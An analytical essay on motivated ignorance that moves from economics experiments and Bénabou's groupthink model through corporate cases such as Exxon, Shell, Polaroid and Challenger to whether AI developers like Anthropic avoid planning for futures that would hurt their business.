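The University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019) describes two ways in which McGoey thinks people practise strategic ignorance: stopping inconvenient truths from coming out, and refusing to ask the right questions. As an example of the first, McGoey says that Tony Blair, as British prime minister, put heavy pressure on the attorney general to halt a bribery investigation into the arms company BAE Systems. McGoey calls the power to halt such an inquiry a type of "institutional strategic ignorance".

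By the stricter definition, only refusing to ask is clearly motivated ignorance. A leader who halts an inquiry keeps other people from learning something, but may already know what they would have found. McGoey's theory still helps explain why an institution might be better off not knowing, but a company can also benefit from ignorance it never chose. To show that people choose ignorance, researchers have to control what participants can learn and what they must give up to learn it.

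### A free button that many people don't press

Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this with small sums of money in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In their basic experiment, a participant could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or split the money so that each got $5. Most participants chose the equal split.

In another version, participants saw their own payoffs but not the stranger's. They knew that the stranger's payoffs might be reversed, and that if so, taking $6 would also be the kinder choice. They could click a button to find out for free. According to Grossman and Hua's review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), 44% chose without clicking.

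Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that people were trying to impress the experimenter. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, stayed ignorant. Some people did so even when it cost them money.

However, the share of people who stayed ignorant in those studies ranged from 16% to 73%, and small design details matter a great deal. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when the computer would show the payoffs by default. Other researchers, including some who studied Norwegian participants, found no effect.

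*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the largest analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% avoided the information. Members of the research team report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that 55% of participants made the generous choice when they saw all the payoffs from the start, compared with 39% when they could choose not to look.

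That fall doesn't prove that people wanted an excuse. Anyone who doesn't click, for whatever reason, sees one option that pays $6 and another that pays $5, and has no reason to think either is better for the stranger. Even a generous person who wasn't paying attention would sensibly take the $6.

Vu and colleagues tried to separate these motives by comparing people who had clicked with people who had received the information automatically. If people had failed to click only out of carelessness, the two groups should have been equally generous. Those who clicked were seven percentage points more generous, so less generous people must have been more likely to stay ignorant. But the same difference would appear if some people were openly selfish and had no use for the information.

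A newer experiment puts the share of excuse-seekers much lower. In a study of 878 people, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same participants make three kinds of choice:

- They divided money between themselves and a charity, and 22.5% stayed ignorant of what the charity would get.
- They divided money between two charities, where one option was fairer and the other gave more in total. Nobody needed an excuse for selfishness here, yet 20.4% stayed ignorant.
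- They divided money between two charities when one option was simply better. Here 13.5% stayed ignorant, most plausibly because they weren't paying attention.

The researchers then looked for people who ignored the payoffs only when their own money was at stake, and who were generous when they couldn't avoid knowing them. These people were fewer than one in twenty participants and made about 21% of the ignorant choices in the first situation. A third of the ignorant choices seemed to come from inattention, and 19% from reluctance to make a difficult trade-off.

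These shares are rough, because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choice, and their participants stayed ignorant only about half as often as usual. The study still weakens the popular reading of the 2007 experiment, because it suggests that much of the ignorance that looks willful may be inattention, even when the information is one click away.

### When the bad news is about oneself

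Medical tests are a closer comparison than the button experiments for someone whose company may be failing, because the bad news is about the person avoiding it and not about harm to others. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most of them considered more serious. Everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. These people paid to stay ignorant, so neither cost nor inattention explains their choice.

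Outside the laboratory, fear only partly explains why people avoid information. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, and 23% of that group said they were afraid to. So about 4% of those tested said fear kept them from getting their result.

Investors similarly check their portfolios less often when the market is down. Golman and colleagues also cite studies in which managers avoided arguments against decisions they were leaning toward, even when those arguments could have prevented a mistake.

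People can also have strategic reasons for ignorance. Even a union leader who doesn't dread the answer may prefer not to poll the members before a negotiation, because it is easier to hold out for more without knowing that they would accept the first offer.

### How much of this applies to companies

Some features of companies should make motivated ignorance more common there than in a laboratory. One is that people in companies share responsibility. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the 2007 experiment that tested the effect of shared responsibility. Two people each chose between the fair and the selfish division, and the selfish one took effect only if both picked it. Each was then much more likely to be selfish. Colleagues also reinforce each other's views, and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that a biased belief is much easier to keep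 when all of one's peers hold it too.

Ignorance is usually the default in a company, because a study doesn't exist until somebody requests and funds it. This default resembles the versions of the button experiment in which the most people stayed ignorant. It also makes inattention a more likely explanation, so a missing study is weaker evidence of motivated ignorance than a refusal to read a finished one.

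Other differences should make companies less prone to motivated ignorance than the participants in these experiments. A participant who stays ignorant saves a dollar, while a company that misjudges its market can lose billions. Companies pay analysts, auditors and risk officers to find bad news, and rivals profit from whatever a company misses. Company planners also don't have to decide alone in a few seconds, as participants do.

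Experiments closer to organizational life give mixed results. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* compared individual decisions with group votes about climate protection. In every setting, selfish choices were less common when people saw the harm to others from the start, but the size of the difference varied. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* found no such effect in a game about bribery. It notes that taking the largest bribe may not break a strong social norm in some settings, and people who don't feel guilty don't need an excuse. The same could be true of managers who see it as their job to put the company's profits first.

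The experiments show that some people will avoid free and useful information, and that how many do so depends heavily on the setting. They give no usable estimate of how often companies avoid such information. A company's ignorance also results from many people's choices, and a careful analyst in one department may know something the board does not.

### Bénabou's model: the choice to face or deny

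Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, analyzes how those choices affect each other. In his model a group works on a joint project, in three stages:

1. Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is good with probability *q*. If it is bad, each person can face it or deny it. Denying it means coming to remember it as good, which takes a small effort *m*.
2. Each person decides whether to work on the project, at a cost *c*. While they wait for the outcome, they enjoy their hopes or suffer from their fears.
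3. The project ends, and everyone gets a payoff.

The project's value is *G* after good news and *B* after bad news. Each person's final payoff is this value multiplied by

*a* × (own work) + (1 − *a*) × (average work of the others),

where work is either 1 or 0. The smaller *a* is, the more each person's fate depends on everybody else. If *B* is negative, people who keep working after bad news make things worse for the whole group, like bankers who go on buying bad mortgages.

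The model's psychological element is *s*, the weight people give to their expectations while they wait. Someone who expects a payoff of 10 enjoys 10*s* in the meantime, even if the payoff never comes, and someone who expects to lose 10 suffers by the same amount. If *s* is zero, expectations bring no pleasure or pain, so nobody in the model denies anything.

People can't fool themselves completely. Someone who remembers good news believes with probability *r* that the news really was good. If they habitually deny bad news, they know that the memory proves nothing, so *r* equals the original probability *q*. If they habitually face bad news, they trust the memory fully, and *r* equals 1.

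Let *d* be the share of the others who are in denial. After bad news, and leaving out discounting over time, the two choices are worth:

- Facing it: (1 + *s*)(1 − *a*)*dB*
- Denying it: −*m* − *c* + *wB* + *s*[*rG* + (1 − *r*)*wB*], where *w* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*

A realist stops working and bears only the harm done by others who carry on, but dreads that harm in advance. A denier bears the burden of both the denial and the work and suffers the full loss in the end, but has pleasant expectations until then.

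### Two outcomes from the same bad news

In this example with invented numbers, good news had a 90% chance (*q* = 0.9), but the news is bad. The project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and half of each person's payoff depends on their own work (*a* = 0.5). Work costs 1, denial costs 0.1, and people give expectations half the weight of results (*s* = 0.5).

| What one person gets | The others face the news | The others deny it |
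|---|---|---|
| **Facing it:** final payoff | 0 | −5 |
| Dread while waiting | 0 | −2.5 |
| Total | **0** | **−7.5** |
| **Denying it:** cost of work and denial | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Final payoff | −5 | −10 |
| Hope while waiting | +5 | +4 |
| Total | **−1.1** | **−7.1** |

Each person does better by facing the news if everyone else faces it (0 against −1.1), and by denying it if everyone else denies it (−7.1 against −7.5). Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that no one gains by switching alone.

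Denying bad news causes this person the same material loss in both columns. The loss is 6.1, of which 5 comes from the results of their own mistaken work and 1.1 from the work and the denial themselves. The emotional gain from denial differs. Among realists, denial replaces a neutral expectation with a hopeful one, a gain of 5, which is less than the loss. Among deniers, it also spares the person from dreading the damage the others are about to do. This raises the gain to 6.5, so the person chooses denial.

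Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". For both equilibria to be possible, the numbers have to satisfy

(1 − *q*)(*G* − *B*) < (1 − *a*)(−*B*).

The left-hand side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust their memory of good news, which is 2 in the example. The right-hand side is the harm each member suffers from other people's denial, which is 5. Everyone faces the bad news when *s* is below about 0.47, and everyone denies it when *s* is above about 0.61. Because 2 is less than 5, there is a range between those values in which the group could settle on either outcome.

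Denial spreads only if it hurts other people. When *B* is positive, as in a sports team where effort helps even in a bad season, a teammate's unrealistic optimism makes the bad news less bad and therefore easier to face. Bénabou counts such optimism as useful morale.

In the example, denial leaves each member of the group with −7.1 instead of 0 after bad news. Each member also gets less after good news, 13 instead of 14, because people who would have denied bad news can't be sure that the good news is real. The habit of denial leaves every member 1.61 worse off when averaged over good and bad news.

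A bigger disaster can either weaken or strengthen denial. If the project is worth −20 after bad news, and everyone else is in denial, facing the news gives −15 and denying it gives −17.6, so the shared denial ends. Bénabou shows that a worse threat can instead push a realistic group into denial when people's fates are closely linked or good news was very likely to begin with.

### Leaders and dissenters

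Bénabou also studies groups with a hierarchy. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's bad decision, while a worker's misplaced effort does the manager little harm. Workers therefore have a much stronger reason to share the manager's denial than the manager has to share theirs. If the imbalance is large enough, the way the manager treats bad news determines how the workers treat it.

A dissenter who repeats bad news after people have committed themselves may be ignored, since by then the news can only spoil their hopes. Yet everyone would have been better off if they had expected someone to speak up, because people have less reason to deny bad news that they will probably have to face later. Bénabou uses this to explain why organizations set up whistleblower protections in advance, even though members may later want to silence the whistleblowers.

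### Where the model stops

Bénabou's main model covers only self-deception, in which everyone has seen the bad news and some people suppress it. A second version covers motivated ignorance, in which people choose whether to become informed at all and prefer uncertainty to be resolved late. An executive who never orders a test is an example. The result is similar to that of the main model. If one person's ignorance leads them to take risks that fall on others, the others also become more inclined to put off finding out.

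Nobody can observe *s* directly, and the model leaves out career incentives. In real companies, employees who privately believe bad news often keep quiet because they fear the boss. This strategic silence can look just like shared denial. The model also assumes that everyone gets the same news, whereas departments in a large company know different things.

Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole company, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. The best evidence he cites is how managers spent their own money. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. This counts against strategic silence, because people who secretly expected a crash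 were unlikely to act that way. It doesn't rule out simple error, since people who spend their days among optimists may get the forecast wrong.

When both equilibria are possible, the model can't predict which one a company will be in. Of two companies with the same products, finances and incentives, one could face bad news while the other denied it. Showing that a company is in denial therefore requires evidence of how its people treated particular bad news when it arrived, not just evidence of high stakes and a shared fate.

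## How organizations have planned around threats to their own business

Outsiders rarely see how people at an AI developer handle bad news, because the company keeps most of the evidence private. But for some older organizations, public inquiries, leaked files and researchers with inside access have shown what happened when planners considered a future that would ruin the organization.

### Exxon and strict climate limits

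In early 2014, two investor groups, As You Sow and Arjuna Capital, filed a shareholder proposal with Exxon. They cited studies suggesting that climate change or carbon regulation could lower demand or prices for fossil fuels. Reuters' *Exxon sees little climate change risk to assets* (2014) reports that Exxon agreed to describe the risk in detail if the investors withdrew the proposal.

ExxonMobil's *Energy and Carbon* discusses a "low carbon scenario" in which governments cut emissions by 80% to keep warming below 2°C. Exxon called this scenario "highly unlikely" because it would make energy too expensive, especially for poor countries. The company was confident that none of its reserves would become "stranded", or impossible to produce and sell at a profit.

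Exxon had some good arguments. It expected to produce its proved reserves within sixteen years on average, before the strictest limits would apply, and even the low-carbon scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA) required new investment in oil. Exxon also required its divisions to include a carbon cost, up to $80 a ton in some countries, in their funding requests. But a study it cited put the carbon price needed for the low-carbon scenario at over $200 a ton by 2050. Exxon wrote that it did not develop alternative versions of its energy forecast, and it published no estimate of how the scenario would affect the company. It also gave two different deadlines for the 80% cut, 2040 and 2050. Emissions would have to fall from 2014 by about 6% a year to meet the first and 4.4% a year to meet the second.

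The report rates "mentioned" on the four-step scale. A low probability doesn't justify only mentioning a threat. A hypothetical company that sees a 5% chance of losing $200 billion has an expected loss of $10 billion, so a $5 million study would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.05%.

So far Exxon's forecast about governments has held up, since the world's carbon emissions from energy are higher than in 2014, but low prices hurt the company anyway. The investors had also asked how sensitive its reserves were to prices, especially its expensive oil sands. Exxon declined to tell them, saying that speculative prices could mislead investors and the figures could help competitors. Carbon Tracker, a think tank critical of the industry, replied that Exxon was underestimating the risk to its business model and that costly projects such as oil sands had reduced its returns. Oil prices collapsed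 later in 2014. In early 2017 Exxon removed about 3.5 billion barrels of oil sands from its proved reserves, nearly as much as it had listed in the 2014 report. It restored them once prices recovered, so they were not stranded for good. For a reverse stress test, Exxon would have had to work out how low prices had to fall, whatever the cause, to put those reserves at risk.

Exxon's decision not to work out the low carbon scenario looks like the strongest sign of motivated ignorance in this case, since the company had the staff to do the work. But managers who sincerely thought the scenario was unlikely might also have skipped it, and worry about competitors is a strategic reason to stay silent.

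### What Exxon's scientists had projected

Exxon's record on climate science is clearer. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all 16 known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, drawn from 12 documents. The scientists had modeled 12 of the projections, mostly with academics, and taken the other four from outside research.

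Between 63% and 83% of the Exxon scientists' projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on the measure and on whether related projections count separately. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections. The scientists also estimated that people could emit between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 without exceeding 2°C of warming. Recent calculations give 442 to 651 billion. Supran and colleagues know of no time when Exxon alerted investors to this limit.

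In 2014 Exxon wrote that it did not model temperatures because the necessary data were well beyond what it could reasonably measure or verify. Yet its own corporate planning department had produced one of the 16 projections in a 1981 forecasting exercise. Exxon also noted that its emissions forecast resembled a pathway used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had already published a central estimate for that pathway of roughly 2.4°C of warming by late this century.

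A company scientist briefed Exxon's management committee on the science of global warming in 1977, and an internal paper with projections circulated widely among managers in 1982. Exxon's chief executives nevertheless called climate models "completely unproven" in 1999 and "not competent" in 2013. This rules out motivated ignorance about warming for the company as a whole, because it had the knowledge and publicly contradicted it, though individual executives three decades later may never have read the old papers.

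Two of the three researchers disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. Their comparison uses public documents that others can check, but it doesn't prove that the 2014 forecast was insincere, because someone can accept the science and still doubt that governments will act. In 2019 a New York judge, ruling on securities law rather than climate science, found that the state had not proved that Exxon misled investors about its use of carbon costs.

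### Scenarios that claimed to meet the Paris goals

Other oil companies did publish low-carbon scenarios. Brecha, Ganti and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal*, ran four of them, and two from the IEA, through the same climate model. To pass, a scenario had to meet three criteria:

- The chance of exceeding 1.5°C never rises above 66%, and is no more than 50% in 2100.
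- The chance of staying below 2°C is always close to 90% or higher.
- Greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero in the second half of the century.

| Scenario | Publisher's claim | Median peak warming | Highest chance of exceeding 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor Rebalance | Well below 2°C | 1.73°C | 78% |
| BP Rapid | Well below 2°C | 1.73°C | 78% |
| BP Net Zero | 1.5°C | 1.65°C | 71% |
| Shell Sky 1.5 | 1.5°C in 2100, after a high overshoot | 1.81°C | 86% |
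| IEA Net Zero 2050 | An even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 1.56°C | 58% |

Only the IEA's Net Zero scenario passed, and narrowly. Its chance of staying below 2°C falls to 89%, and a different method of estimating the gases it left out would have put it in a worse category.

Shell's scenario allowed for total emissions of 747 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and Equinor's for 740 billion, but only Shell claimed that its scenario would limit warming to 1.5°C. Shell's scenario relied heavily on forests and land to absorb carbon, and its energy demand was about 50% higher than in scenarios that meet that goal.

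The companies had described a future that threatened them, but in a version that allowed for more use of their products. That could reflect wishful thinking, a sincere belief that the world will need oil and gas for longer, or a looser reading of "well below 2°C", for which the Paris Agreement gives no number. Six scenarios are too few to show a bias, and the IEA's older scenario also failed, although the IEA doesn't sell oil.

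Publishing scenarios can also create legal risk. A Dutch court drew on scenarios from the IEA and from Shell itself when it ordered the company in 2021 to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024, but by then lawyers at other companies had seen a reason to put less in writing.

### When the exercise itself is the bad news

Published plans rarely show how managers react when someone makes them look at a threat. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, observed such reactions directly at a large company they call Beta Co. They interviewed its nine senior managers and then took them through a scenario exercise, in which a team imagines several futures and tests its strategy against each.

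Managers at Beta Co already knew that they were in trouble. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, quote one who feared that new technology could kill the main product by 2005, 2010 or 2015. The same manager suggested that the company might not need to diversify if it came to dominate its market. Another saw "no real rush to adapt", and a third said the decision belonged to the board.

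Hodgkinson and Wright explain these remarks with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who face a serious threat and see no good way out feel intense stress, which they may relieve by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else, or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. Janis and Mann call this defensive avoidance.

The scenario exercise made matters worse. The managers concluded that new technology would certainly replace their main product eventually. None of the strategies they devised worked across all the scenarios, and they kept their old one. O'Keefe and Wright (2010), in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, add that the chief executive's strong need for control magnified the team's defenses, and that the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

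Defensive avoidance of this kind is closer to self-deception than to motivated ignorance, because the managers had described the threat themselves. A less psychological explanation is that staying put was reasonable if every alternative was as bad. The researchers also sorted the interviews into categories taken from the theory, and they were explaining the failure of an exercise they had run themselves.

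A second case makes their reading more plausible. Wright and colleagues ran similar workshops at a whisky bottler whose managers worried about depending on two brands but thought better options existed. The managers found they were bearing risks for both suppliers and customers, and asked the parent company for control of the whole supply chain. Eighteen months later, a director said they had it. The comparison suggests managers are more willing to examine a threat when they expect to find a way out, though it covers only two companies.

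At an engine-parts maker, in contrast, the obstacle was the chief executive. The company planned to raise production from about 20,000 units a year to as many as 100,000, even though its main customer had cut its forecast from 5,000 units a month to 2,700. O'Keefe and Wright interviewed six directors in private and circulated a 22-page report of their anonymous comments. All except the chief executive saw the expansion as very risky. The exercise stalled, key directors withdrew, and the chief executive's view did not change. Since the other directors recognized the danger and said so in their comments, the evidence points to the chief executive's power over the decision rather than shared denial.

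### Failures that need no wish to be ignorant

Managers can also miss a threat without wanting to ignore it. Researchers call the broad pattern strategic inertia. Perini (2024) defines it as top managers failing to reorient a company after outside changes have made its position unfit for the future, a definition that does not specify the cause of the failure.

**Beliefs about how money is made.** Polaroid, the maker of instant cameras, studied digital photography early and well, as Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti describe in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000). It set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 it was putting 42% of its research budget into digital imaging. By 1992 it had a working digital camera prototype with about four times as many pixels as most rivals offered. But it didn't launch the camera until 1996, when the market was already crowded, and Polaroid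 filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Polaroid's leaders believed that a company should sell cameras cheaply and make its profit on film, which earned a margin of about 70%. When staff proposed digital products with a margin of 38%, executives asked why they would want that. Polaroid had paid for research to invent a digital camera, which is evidence that its leaders weren't avoiding knowledge of the technology. Still, a belief is easier to hold on to when it protects the company's most profitable product.

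Such beliefs can also narrow what managers notice. Wright and colleagues describe a study of Scottish knitwear makers, who produced less than 5% of the world's knitwear but named almost only other Scottish companies as serious competitors.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term **structural secrecy** in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing things. The organization splits work among specialists and each level passes a shorter summary upward, so the people at the top can end up uninformed even if nobody hides anything.

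Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas could damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. NASA repeatedly accepted the damage as a tolerable risk in its reviews. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. A seal failed and seven astronauts died. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the disagreement.

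Vaughan rejects the theory that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on schedule pressure, and criticized managers at one NASA center for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The top officials' ignorance fits structural secrecy well, since no warning reached them. Structural secrecy is a weaker explanation for the managers in the middle, who heard the engineers' objections.

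In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term **fantasy documents** for plans that reassure people but could not work. Organizations tend to write them for disasters that nobody has managed successfully. One of Clarke's examples is the oil spill plan for Alaska's Prince William Sound. Alyeska, a consortium of oil companies that included Exxon, wrote the plan and ran the pipeline and the port.

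Alyeska planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels, which it considered very unlikely, and promised to have equipment on the scene within about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. The equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews eventually recovered only about 14% of the oil. Nobody had cleaned up such a large spill in open water before, so the planners had no experience to draw on.

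Clarke doesn't think organizations that write such plans are necessarily lying, because they often come to believe the plans themselves. A state official had warned in 1984 that Alyeska's ability to respond was in doubt, so someone could have checked by holding a realistic drill. Alyeska's plan would still have been rated "planned for" on the four-step scale, because the scale doesn't measure quality.

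### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Royal Dutch Shell is the standard example of a company that faced an unwelcome future in time to prepare for it. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario work, described the case in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles. In 1972 his team told senior managers that the oil industry's steady growth was about to end. Exporters such as Saudi Arabia already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they would gain little by pumping more oil each year and might do better to leave it in the ground. The team therefore expected oil prices to rise sharply within a few years.

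In October 1973 Arab oil exporters cut production and stopped shipments to the United States and some other countries. By January the price of oil had risen about fourfold, to nearly $12 a barrel. According to Wack, Shell's scenarios helped it respond sooner than its rivals, for example by building fewer new refineries and upgrading existing ones to get more valuable products from each barrel.

There are good reasons to doubt how much the scenarios helped. The best-known account comes from the man who ran the project, and even he wrote that many managers listened to the presentations without changing what they did. Shell also bought half of a nuclear reactor business from Gulf Oil in 1973 and lost heavily on it, even though the company had correctly forecast expensive oil, which should have made nuclear power more attractive.

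The oil shock was also less threatening to Shell than strict climate limits would be to an oil company. Exporting countries took over many of the oil fields, which was a serious loss, but customers still needed oil and paid much more for it. The case is good evidence that planners can get managers to consider an unpleasant future the company could survive, but weaker evidence that they could do the same for one in which customers stop buying the product.

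### Why famous cases mislead

Researchers write about Polaroid and *Challenger* because they ended badly, and this makes such failures look more common than they are. Suppose 200 companies face a serious threat. Forty don't plan for it, and 30 of those collapse. The other 160 do plan, and 10 collapse anyway. Someone who studies only the 40 collapses will find that 75% of those companies had failed to plan, although only 20% of all 200 had.

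Success stories about planning often rest on weak evidence. *Scenario Planning in Organizations* credits scenarios with anticipating the oil shocks of the 1970s, but acknowledges that few people have studied the method rigorously. According to *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, the literature is full of apparent successes that are "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint".

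Comparisons between similar organizations are more informative. Wright and colleagues describe a study that compared two railroads using 25 years of their letters to shareholders. The railroad that survived kept adjusting its strategy as conditions changed, while the other made no fundamental change until it was nearly bankrupt.

Experiments avoid the selection problem, but the stakes are lower. Phadnis (2014) found that scenarios changed experts' judgments about long-range investments, and that experts who had used several scenarios preferred more flexible options. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a business game in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to switch to the winning strategy, but the exercise helped less if they had done very well with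 the old one.

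## Whether motivated ignorance explains the gaps

An oil company that published no figures for strict climate limits and a camera maker that launched its digital product too late had different reasons for failing to act on a threat. AI developers' documents have gaps of their own, above all about what the companies would do if revenue fell. A critic could argue that people at these companies would rather not know:

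1. The planning documents treat futures that would hurt the business lightly.
2. The developers could have examined those futures.
3. Treating them lightly serves the business.
4. A wish not to know explains the light treatment better than the alternatives do.

The first three premises could all be true of a company whose staff know everything and keep quiet about it, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth.

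### How lightly the documents treat these futures

Anthropic's safety policy does not cover how the company would fund its safeguards if revenue fell, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits in its framework to paying for large harms. But Anthropic has been frank about other unwelcome subjects. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of risk reports, was grateful for the one Anthropic published in August 2026 because the company revealed some alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, provided that it wasn't silently omitting the worst. Executives have also written essays about slowing down.

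A company can be candid about dangerous models and still have no plan for losing its income. The gaps are real in a narrow sense, in that developers publish little about what they themselves would do after losing money or permission to operate. The evidence is best for Anthropic, because it has published the most. Nobody can yet compare OpenAI's framework with its warnings to investors, since its prospectus isn't public. Google could survive a price war on its advertising income, so motivated ignorance is hardly needed to explain why it writes little about that risk.

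### Whether developers could have looked

Anthropic has warned investors about price cuts, new government orders and uninsurable disasters, so its staff have clearly thought of all three. Planning for these events is much harder than warning about them, and some have no precedent, but the early steps only require arithmetic. A finance team with access to the company's contracts could calculate how far prices would have to fall before lenders could demand repayment, without predicting what any government will do.

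This evidence also weakens the critic's charge of motivated ignorance, because a company that describes a future to investors in detail isn't ignorant of it. The charge can then apply only to narrower questions, such as how long Anthropic could go without sales before it ran out of cash, and Anthropic may have answers to those too.

### Whether the business gains

Motivated ignorance probably explains the gaps in the short run. A protected safety budget ties up money that could go into growth. Under American securities law, a company may even benefit from not calculating how these futures would affect it. A company selling shares must describe "known" trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect its results, and an effect that nobody has calculated is easier to leave out. But the law also gives companies a reason to investigate, because a careful investigation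 protects directors and banks from liability.

A developer may have a financial reason to put off studying a threat to its business until it has sold its shares, even if it has about $900 billion of commitments and might seem to have more to lose from ignorance than anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study of price wars would save a company $2 billion in later losses, but has a 60% chance of producing bad news that the company would have to disclose and that would cut the proceeds of its share sale by $4 billion. Running the study before the sale would cost $2.4 billion on average, more than the $2 billion it would save. Running it afterwards would bring most of the savings at much less cost. Anthropic sold its shares in November, so if this was why it hadn't done the analysis, it can be expected to do it soon.

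Even if a company gains from a gap in its plans, that doesn't show why the gap exists. Competition could produce the same result even if nobody avoided the question. A developer that insisted on the right to cancel its computing contracts would have paid more for them and grown more slowly, and might have dropped out of the leading group. Someone who studies only the leaders would then find companies with few such protections.

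### Five other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that these subjects fall outside a safety framework's scope. An airline's maintenance manual doesn't cover bankruptcy, and nobody thinks the airline is avoiding the subject. Neither California nor the EU requires a framework to include a financial plan, and a developer's finance staff may handle prices and contracts competently in separate documents. This explains many of the gaps. It is less convincing when a shortage of money could stop the safeguards, because the shortage is then a safety problem, as it would be for an airline that might skip inspections to save cash.

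A company may also have plans and keep them private. If a developer published the price at which it would default, its rivals would know how far to cut their own prices, and its suppliers would know how badly it might need better terms. But secrecy doesn't explain why a company wouldn't at least say that it has a plan and name the officer in charge, since that would reveal very little.

Lawyers also have good reasons to keep some subjects out of a framework. A company that admits in its prospectus that it might cause more damage than it could pay for is protected from investors who might sue over an omission. The same admission in a safety framework could help victims argue that the company foresaw the harm, and California could fine the company for breaking any extra promise it makes there. Legal caution would therefore explain why Anthropic has warned investors about losses that its safety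 policy barely covers.

Leaders may simply think these futures are unlikely. Anthropic kept growing quickly even though open-weight models were only months behind, and the government soon lifted its June order. An executive could reasonably conclude that the company copes well with such threats. This explanation is less convincing for a halt, because Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government impose one. A cheap study of an event can also be worthwhile even if the event is improbable.

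Finally, perhaps nobody knows how to plan for these futures. No frontier developer has been through a long halt, and a plan to pay for a $10 trillion disaster could easily become what Lee Clarke calls a fantasy document, a plan that reassures people but couldn't work. Publishing no plan may be more honest than publishing a useless one. But checking customers' nationality or setting a minimum safety budget doesn't require a new method.

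The explanations lead to different expectations about what outsiders would find:

| Explanation | Internal documents | Securities filings | Revisions over time | Treatment of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated ignorance | No analysis, and signs that someone turned one down | General warnings without figures | Gaps remain after outsiders point them out, and definitions shift to avoid bad news | Managers discourage people from asking the question |
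| Outside the document's scope | Analysis in the finance or legal department | Specific warnings about the business | The framework stays silent while other documents improve | Managers send the question to another department |
| Secret plans | Detailed plans with few readers | Warnings without the figures rivals could use | Details come out once they are no longer sensitive | Staff argue freely inside, and the company punishes leaks |
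| Legal caution | Confidential legal advice and few ordinary memos | Full warnings, because omissions are riskier | Wording changes after lawsuits and new laws | Staff can object in person but not in writing |
| Sincere belief that the event is unlikely | A short estimate with reasons | Brief, standard warnings | Plans appear as the event comes closer | Leaders answer critics with their own estimates |
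| No known way to plan | Abandoned drafts and requests for help | Warnings that admit uncertainty | Plans improve after trials | Leaders ask critics for proposals |

Several of these explanations could be true of one company at once. Securities filings do little to distinguish ignorance from secrecy, because a company could leave figures out of a warning for either reason. Internal documents would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see any. METR is an exception, because its staff have read private versions of Anthropic's risk reports and could compare them with the public ones.

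### How Anthropic reported its own acceleration

METR made that comparison for the sections on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Faster research is good news for Anthropic's investors and wouldn't damage its business. But if AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, and the case for government limits would be stronger. The reports therefore show how Anthropic handles an awkward finding.

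The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in its review but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still made that last criticism after taking into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

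A company might run a weak survey because it preferred not to know the answer, or because its staff were busy or careless. Anthropic's later actions make avoidance less likely, because by August it was estimating the acceleration and was willing to show METR its reasoning.

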